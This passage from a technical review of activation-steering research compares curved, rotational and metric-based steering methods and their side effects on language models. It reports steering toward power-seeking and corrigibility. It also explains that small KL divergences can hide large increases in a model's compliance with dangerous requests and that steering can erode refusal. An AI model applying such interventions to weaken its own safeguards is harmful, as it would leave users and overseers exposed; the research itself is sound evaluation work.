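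As evidence of curvature, Raval and colleagues report that geodesics between activations are much longer than straight lines. They estimate the geodesics with variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. But they measure the geodesic in units of the reconstructed activations and the straight line in units of the compressed coordinates. Even in a flat space, the ratio of the two lengths would be 5 if the reconstruction stretched every distance by a factor of 5. Their metric also adds length where the autoencoders' outputs differ. For both reasons, a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show that the activations lie on a curved surface.

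An artificial test gives clearer evidence that Curveball steering can help when the data are curved. Raval and colleagues placed two classes of points on patches of spheres in 512 dimensions and made the spheres smaller to increase the curvature. Linear and Curveball steering did about equally well at low curvature, but at high curvature Curveball's results lay about three times closer to the surface than linear steering's.

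The results on real models were mixed. For the first four traits in the table, the numbers are the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer. For the last four, they are the increase in the 0–100 score that another language model gave to open-ended responses.

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
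|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones, with one tie. Some of the multiple-choice gains may reflect a weak baseline. On Phi-3.5-mini, linear steering changed the multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points, although it raised the open-ended scores by 61 to 90. The comparison also isn't matched, because the table shows each method at its best strength and omits side effects.

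Raval and colleagues suggest predicting where Curveball will help by checking whether it takes larger steps for activations further from their counterparts in the other class. The rank correlation between step size and distance was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, −0.42 for corrigibility, and between 0 and 0.14 for the open-ended traits. This fits the Llama results quite well, but they noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and in only eight traits.

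### Rotation at constant length

A sphere is the simplest curved surface to steer along, because nobody has to fit it. Staying on it means rotating an activation toward the concept without changing its length. Let s be the concept direction scaled to length 1, r the length of h, and v the unit vector along the part of h at right angles to s. The rotated activation is

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

where γ is the cosine between the new activation and s. COAST keeps the length constant in the same way.

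Two findings support trying this. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, 2026) measured the length of the last token's activation in four models and found that its standard deviation was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. Adding a large vector can therefore produce a length the model rarely encounters. An activation's direction also seems to contain nearly all its information about a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, ICML 2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes worked about as well on activations scaled to length 1, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

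Aparin and Gaintseva found that steering shouldn't preserve length at high strength. They compared rotating h until its cosine with s is γ with adding αs, where α is chosen for each token to reach the same cosine. The two steered activations then point in the same direction and differ only in length. If h starts at right angles to s, addition makes it 1/√(1 − γ²) times as long, which is 5% longer at γ = 0.3 and 40% longer at γ = 0.7. Rotation to γ = 0.7 keeps the total length fixed, so it shrinks everything other than the concept to 71% of its original size.

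At high γ, rotation did much more damage than addition. It caused a larger rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a larger drop in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Aparin and Gaintseva then changed only the length of the rotated activation. At γ = 0.7, making it 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They didn't try increases above 20%, so the best length could be greater still. They ran all the tests at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

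Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. Normalisation makes this doubtful, because the next layer divides the activation by its length before using it, and so receives the same mixture of concept and context even if the activation is 20% longer. But later layers add their outputs to the unnormalised running sum, and the same additions turn a longer activation less. Perhaps a longer activation helps by limiting how much those layers' outputs can disrupt the model's processing when their input is unusual, although no experiment has tested this.

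A cosine of 0.7 is also an extreme intervention, since about half of the activation's squared length then lies along a single direction. At moderate strengths, addition changes the length so little that the two methods give nearly the same result. Preserving length doesn't guarantee good results either. Rescaling the activation to its original length after ordinary addition made little difference, and two length-preserving methods affected perplexity quite differently because they rotated individual tokens by different amounts.

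**A spherical bridge.** COBRAS, by Dalili and colleagues, also keeps activations on a sphere but doesn't rotate them all toward the same direction. It is based on the Schrödinger bridge, the most likely way for a cloud of randomly moving particles to get from one given distribution to another, in this case from activations with the undesired behaviour to activations with the desired behaviour. At each of several small steps, the method pulls the activation toward nearby desired examples and pushes it away from nearby undesired ones. It weakens or switches off the steering for prompts unlike the examples.

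On TruthfulQA, COBRAS had the highest combined score for truthfulness and informativeness in all four models. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it scored 68.1%, compared with 43.0% without steering, 61.0% for contrastive activation addition and 63.5% for an earlier spherical method. In Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B it led the next best method by half a point or less. When Dalili and colleagues gave every method the same rule for switching steering off, its lead over the spherical method in LLaMA-3.1-8B shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9. They also report that COBRAS did worse in that model when they replaced the sphere with Euclidean geometry. This is the most direct evidence here that the geometry contributes.

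### From weekdays to open-ended traits

The clearest evidence for curved paths comes from questions with a known order, a short list of possible answers and a single token to predict. In these tasks, the output directly shows where the model is on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested concepts like refusal and sycophancy, and that outputs may reflect the structure of such concepts less directly.

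For honesty, the usual data consist of honest and dishonest examples, and the averages of these two groups determine a straight line but not a curve. To fit a curve, a researcher would also need examples of intermediate degrees of honesty and an order to put them in. It isn't obvious whether an evasive answer belongs between a true one and a lie or off to one side. Tone may need a surface with several dimensions, and far more examples to fit it, because a sentence can be friendly, formal and ironic at once.

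A method that finds the shape from the activations would avoid the ordering problem. *PersonaManifold* (2026) connects each persona's activation to its nearest neighbours and steers along the shortest route through this network. According to the paper, this improves most on a straight line where the route is much longer, and the two methods are equivalent where the surface is nearly flat. Finding curvature in one trait is therefore no reason to expect it in another, and many traits may be flat enough over the distances people steer that a fixed vector works as well.

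The test also has to include open-ended text, because results on multiple-choice questions don't always carry over. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used ordinary contrastive activation addition and scored the responses for the target behaviour. For sycophancy, steering worked as intended: subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score, to 2.51. For hallucination, both adding and subtracting the vector raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A curved path might correct such failures, but they could equally come from a vector that represents the wrong thing, in which case a better path between the same two averages wouldn't help.

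## From changed token probabilities to changed behaviour

People who steer a model mostly care about its answers, which the metrics in the earlier sections don't measure directly. The Fisher and pullback metrics measure changes in next-token probabilities, and the covariance metrics measure how large a step is relative to the spread of activations. A step that is small under one of these metrics could still change the text in unwanted ways.

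### What a small KL divergence guarantees

For KL divergence, there is an exact link to behaviour. Let K be the divergence between the original and the steered distribution of whole responses to a prompt. Pinsker's inequality limits how much steering can change the probability of any yes-or-no property of the response, such as whether it contains a refusal. The change is at most

√(K/2)

K is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, so it grows with the length of the response. Sadeghi and Becker allowed between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats per prediction on neutral text. At the same average, a 200-token answer would have a K of 0.26 to 0.56 nats, and the limit would be 36 to 53 percentage points. Even this weak intervention could therefore, in principle, make a rare behaviour common. The limit reaches 100 points when K is 2 nats, so it doesn't rule out any change in behaviour at or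 above that value. MISVO's responses had a K of 47.5 nats.

A smaller K lowers this ceiling for every behaviour, but below the ceiling, the intervention with the smaller K can still change behaviour more. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" one time in a thousand, and steering raises this to one in twenty while scaling down the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor. The KL divergence is 0.046 nats. Changing the probabilities of "big" and "large" from 50% each to 35% and 65% gives 0.047 nats. If the model usually complies after writing "Sure", the first change makes it about 50 times as likely to help with the request, while few readers would notice the second.

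### What four measures of side effects miss

**KL divergence over non-concept tokens.** Wang and colleagues use this measure, which ignores the total probability of the concept's own tokens. In the "He is my" example, it was 0 for a vector that cut the combined probability of "father" and "mother" from a half to a tenth.

Park and colleagues count the pair as one item, which captures this loss but can hide inconsistent effects. For example, a step might favour "mother" over "father" but also "king" over "queen", and the total for each pair would not show this.

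Both versions account for only a single prediction, but the steered activation also affects later positions through attention. A direction that barely affects the next token could still affect a token fifty positions later. This is a particular concern for the pullback metric, which favours directions that barely change the next prediction. FishBack's main experiments score only next-token distributions, so they don't show how often this happens.

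Averaging **KL divergence on neutral text** over many passages covers more positions, but only in text of that kind. A vector that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests may hardly affect its predictions on an encyclopedia article, which contains nothing to refuse. *CANS* (2026) presents a method that scales individual neurons instead of adding a vector, and uses KL divergence on general-purpose prompts as a proxy for the model's abilities. The divergence was related to performance on ability tests, but the paper does not treat it as a guarantee.

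Benchmark accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the model still gets the question right. Accuracy also stays the same if steering breaks 30 answers and fixes 30 others.

**Judged traits.** A judge, usually another language model, can rate whole answers for traits such as empathy or caution. These ratings come closest to what a reader would notice, but they cover only the listed traits, and only when the prompts give those traits a chance to appear. Judges also make mistakes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* checked its judge against one human rater on 15 behaviours. The rank correlation ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and passed the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

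### Scoring a method by a measure it did not minimise

A method that minimises length under a particular metric will do well when researchers score it with the same metric, even if the metric is a bad one. In the earlier example with true metric diag(1, 100), the proxy diag(100, 1) gave the step (0.0099, 0.990). Measured by the proxy, the squared length of this step is 0.99, compared with 25.25 for the Euclidean step, so a researcher using the proxy could report a 25-fold improvement over Euclidean steering. Measured by the true metric, the squared length of the same step is almost four times that of the Euclidean step.

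KL divergence is a better choice than an arbitrary matrix because it measures a real change in the output. But the problem remains in a weaker form. For small steps, the pullback rule minimises KL divergence by construction, so Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts could neither strengthen nor weaken this result. Their experiments can show how big the advantage is and whether it survives larger steps, but no number of KL measurements can show whether a reader would prefer the resulting text.

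An independent measure also helps to detect changes that a method's own objective doesn't measure. If a method keeps one kind of change small by taking a longer step in other directions, the quantity it minimises will reflect only the improvement, but a judge who reads the answers could notice changes caused by the longer step.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

The broadest evidence on judged traits comes from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). The researchers steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with mean differences, each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, refusal, giving examples and adding security checks to code. Steering reliably changed 52, 52 and 47 of them respectively, as intended, and the researchers used only the vectors that did so.

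The researchers applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four answers per prompt and strength, about 128,000 answers per model in total. The prompts ranged from coding problems to complaints and borderline-harmful requests, so that most behaviours had a chance to appear. Gemma-4-31B then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each combination of a steered and a measured behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores and recorded the total change over the range of strengths.

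After correction for the number of tests, effects were significant in 33% of combinations on Gemma-3-4B and in about half on the other two models. A typical steering vector therefore changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

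These side effects appeared in fluent text. The researchers chose steering strengths at which the perplexity of the steered text under the original model rose by at most 20%, or 0.18 nats per token, although three of the Gemma-3-4B vectors turned out to exceed their limits. Text can evidently have nearly normal perplexity and still differ in dozens of traits.

A single pattern, from short answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. A vector that makes answers more elaborate tends to add examples, explanations and suggestions at the same time, and the judge scores each separately. But about half of the significant effects remained mostly intact after the researchers removed this pattern.

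### Why similarity is a poor guide to side effects

Some practitioners check for side effects in advance by computing the cosine between a new steering vector and the vector for a behaviour they want to protect. The cosine is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, so its sign can't correctly predict both effects when they have opposite signs. In the 67-behaviour data, this happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. There were 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen2.5-7B. A stricter test on each pair confirmed all 39 on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could test on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 on Qwen2.5-7B.

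No inner product between steering vectors can predict both effects in such a pair. For any metric M,

v_AᵀMv_B = v_BᵀMv_A

so the forecast for the effect of A on B is the same as the forecast for the effect of B on A. If the two effects have opposite signs, one forecast has to be wrong. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors to get a cosine doesn't help, and neither does choosing a better M.

Symmetry alone doesn't explain how badly cosines did, however. A symmetric forecast can still get one effect right in every opposite-signed pair and both effects right in every other pair. With 18% to 26% of pairs having opposite signs, it could predict 87% to 91% of the signs correctly. The measured performance was far below what symmetry allows. The table gives the share of variation in side effects that each similarity measure explained for behaviours left out of the fit:

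| Model | Raw cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6% | up to 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1% | up to 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 16% to 17% |

The whitened cosine uses M = Σ⁻¹, the Mahalanobis metric, with some of the Euclidean metric mixed in. It was the best of the alternatives on both Gemma models, but on Qwen2.5-7B the raw cosine was better. Knowing which cosine to use would require measuring the side effects first. Whitening's advantage came almost entirely from one component that the steering vectors share. Without that component, the whitened cosine explained no more than about 3% on any model.

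The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the vector's effect on refusal, so a low cosine is no evidence that the vector leaves refusal behaviour unchanged.

One reason is that some behaviours change much more easily than others. The behaviour the judge scored accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of the effects, while the behaviour the researchers steered accounted for only 5% to 15%. A cosine contains no information about how easily a behaviour changes.

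### Measuring similarity and computing a vector are different uses

The symmetry argument applies only to metrics that compare finished steering vectors, and a metric may still be useful for computing one. Suppose that thoroughness depends only on the first entry of an activation and disclosure of uncertainty only on the second, so the probes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let the steering vectors be the mean differences, (1, 0.5) for thoroughness and (−0.5, 1) for disclosure. Adding the thoroughness vector raises disclosure by 0.5, but adding the disclosure vector lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The two vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero and wrongly predicts that neither vector affects the other behaviour.

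The constrained-minimum rule with the Euclidean metric instead turns the probes into the steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both side effects disappear. The Euclidean metric works well here for computing the vectors, even though it failed as a measure of similarity. All 67 vectors in the study were mean differences, which are computed without a metric, so we can't tell from its results whether another way of computing them would have caused fewer side effects.

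If one fixed metric M produced every vector, the effects on the probes would again be symmetric, this time in sign. The vector for A would be a positive multiple of M⁻¹q_A, so its effect on B's probe would have the sign of q_BᵀM⁻¹q_A, and B's vector would affect A's probe with the same sign. For small steps, A and B could then have opposite-signed effects on each other only if behaviour didn't follow the probes. Repeating the 67-behaviour experiment with such vectors would test this.

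### Forecasting with a probe and a displacement

The researchers' own method for predicting side effects avoids the symmetry problem by giving each behaviour two vectors. The steering vector v_A represents the intervention on A. A probe r_B, which reads activations four or five layers later, represents B. A linear map W predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and the forecast for the effect of A on B is

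r_BᵀWv_A

Here Wᵀr_B is a probe at the steering layer. It has the same form as Jᵀβ in the pullback calculation, but uses a map fitted to data instead of the Jacobian. The formula multiplies a probe by a displacement, which requires no metric. Swapping A and B changes both vectors, so the two forecasts can have different signs.

Fitting W and the probes took between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and no steering. The researchers then ranked the behaviours by predicted effect and compared this ranking with the measured one for each steered behaviour, using only target behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. For the largest tenth of each method's predictions, they also checked the sign:

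| Model | Rank correlation, raw cosine | Rank correlation, propagation | Correct sign, raw cosine | Correct sign, propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 66% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.14 | 0.39 | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.35 | 67% | 71% |

Propagation clearly ranked the side effects better than raw cosine did. Its sign accuracy was also well above the 50% to 58% from always guessing the more common sign, but it differed from raw cosine's by only 2 to 4 points, too little to rule out chance. Unlike raw cosine, propagation can also make predictions for behaviours without a working steering vector.

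Most of the remaining error came from the probes. On Gemma-3-4B, replacing the predicted change in activations with the actual change under steering left the rank correlation at 0.33. Refitting the probes to the measured side effects of other vectors raised it to 0.65. The directions that best detect a behaviour in ordinary text apparently differ from those that predict it in steered text.

Every method that starts from a probe relies on the probe to track the behaviour in steered text. If it does so poorly, even the exact metric will give an efficient way to change something other than that behaviour.

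### Orthogonal coordinates for two traits

Another way to deal with interference is to choose coordinates in which the steering vectors are orthogonal, which amounts to choosing a metric under which their inner product is zero. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their aim was a model that is warm but not sycophantic. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

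| Intervention | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonal coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonal coordinates with target positions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warm answers, while adding warmth hardly affected sycophancy. The second result may be a ceiling effect, because the model already chose sycophantic answers 85% of the time. The orthogonal versions recovered only about a third of the lost warmth.

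It is unclear why orthogonal coordinates helped when the method only adds the vectors. Let the columns of U be the two steering vectors. The method writes the part of the activation in their span as Uz, changes z to z + a, and converts back, which gives Uz + Ua. Adding the vectors directly would give the same result, so the rise from 30.0 to 42.0 must come from something else, such as different step sizes.

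The method in the last row moves each coordinate to a chosen position instead of adding a fixed amount. Here the choice of coordinates does affect the result, but the score was only one point higher. We can't conclude from these numbers that orthogonality under a new metric prevents interference between traits.

### SteerScope: steering compared with prompting

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues made a broader comparison. They applied their new test suite, SteerScope, to 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, with 500 concepts for most methods. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2.

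To measure side effects, Yang and colleagues combined eleven scores. Two are the judge's ratings of fluency and of relevance to the instruction. The others cover knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each score k, let b_k be its value without steering, s_k its value with steering and r_k its possible range, after reversing the scores for which lower is better. The combined side effect is

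(1/11) Σ_k (b_k − s_k)/r_k

A value of 0.10 means that the scores got worse by an average of 10% of their range. The metric measures damage, whereas the 67-behaviour study measured any change, so an improvement in one score can offset harm in another. Some weak interventions improved scores, and on the knowledge test for the smaller model, reversing the direction of steering removed the gain or turned it into a loss. An average can also hide a serious failure. If compliance with harmful requests rose by 55 points and nothing else changed, the combined side effect would be only 0.05.

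On both models, every activation-steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused larger combined side effects. The best alternative to prompting was A-PSR, which learns to reproduce the effect of a prompt and adjusts the steering strength for each token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs more of the concept than a prompt provides could reasonably accept the larger side effects.

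The result doesn't depend much on the equal weights. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights on each model, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both measures at once. When they put most of the weight on a few scores, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The separate scores often ranked the methods differently, especially on the smaller model, so the choice between two steering methods can depend on which side effect matters most.

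The task may also favour prompting, because the prompts explicitly ask the model to mention the concept even when it doesn't fit the question, and an instruction-tuned model can easily do that. The comparison could turn out differently for traits that a model can't change on request.

Side effects also depended on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues set each method's strength using English prompts and then tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On the smaller model, the changes in the judge's scores were:

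| Method and prompts | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR, English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR, other languages | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Mean difference, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

In the other languages, the mean difference expressed the concept equally well but did more than twice as much damage. An English test of side effects would have missed most of this damage, and a metric computed only from English text could miss it too.

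Two of the methods use geometry much as the earlier sections do. Spherical Steering rotates activations at constant length, and HiDRA steers in a larger space built from random projections. Neither raised the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by as much as 0.1 on English prompts in the language test, whereas the mean difference did. The gain from adding the weights of a linear probe was also below 0.1. That fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good probes can be poor steering vectors, although SteerScope compares methods at their best strengths, not at equal side effects. None of the 23 methods computed its vector with a Fisher, pullback or covariance metric, so SteerScope's results don't show whether such a metric would close the gap to prompting.

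### How large an improvement to expect in text

COAST and MISVO come closer to testing a metric on generated text. COAST's covariance metric gave almost the same results as plain rotation. MISVO's Fisher penalty gave higher rewards than a Euclidean penalty, but the Euclidean penalty allowed far less change.

Small differences like COAST's are hard to interpret because a real improvement in KL divergence may barely change how the text is judged. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step size, while the judge's scores in the 67-behaviour study changed roughly in proportion to the step size. FishBack typically cuts KL divergence by a factor of 1.30 to 2.45 compared with its Euclidean version. If side effects scale with the square root of KL divergence, this would reduce them by 12% to 36%.

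A median side effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points would then shrink by less than 0.1. The 67-behaviour study, with 1,920 answers for each steered behaviour, could only detect effects of at least 0.10 to 0.12 points. For a null result to count as evidence that the metric makes no difference, a test would need more answers per behaviour or would have to pool many behaviours. Under the same assumption, the much larger reductions that Picozzi measured, often tenfold or more, would shrink side effects by at least two thirds, which a study of the same size could detect.
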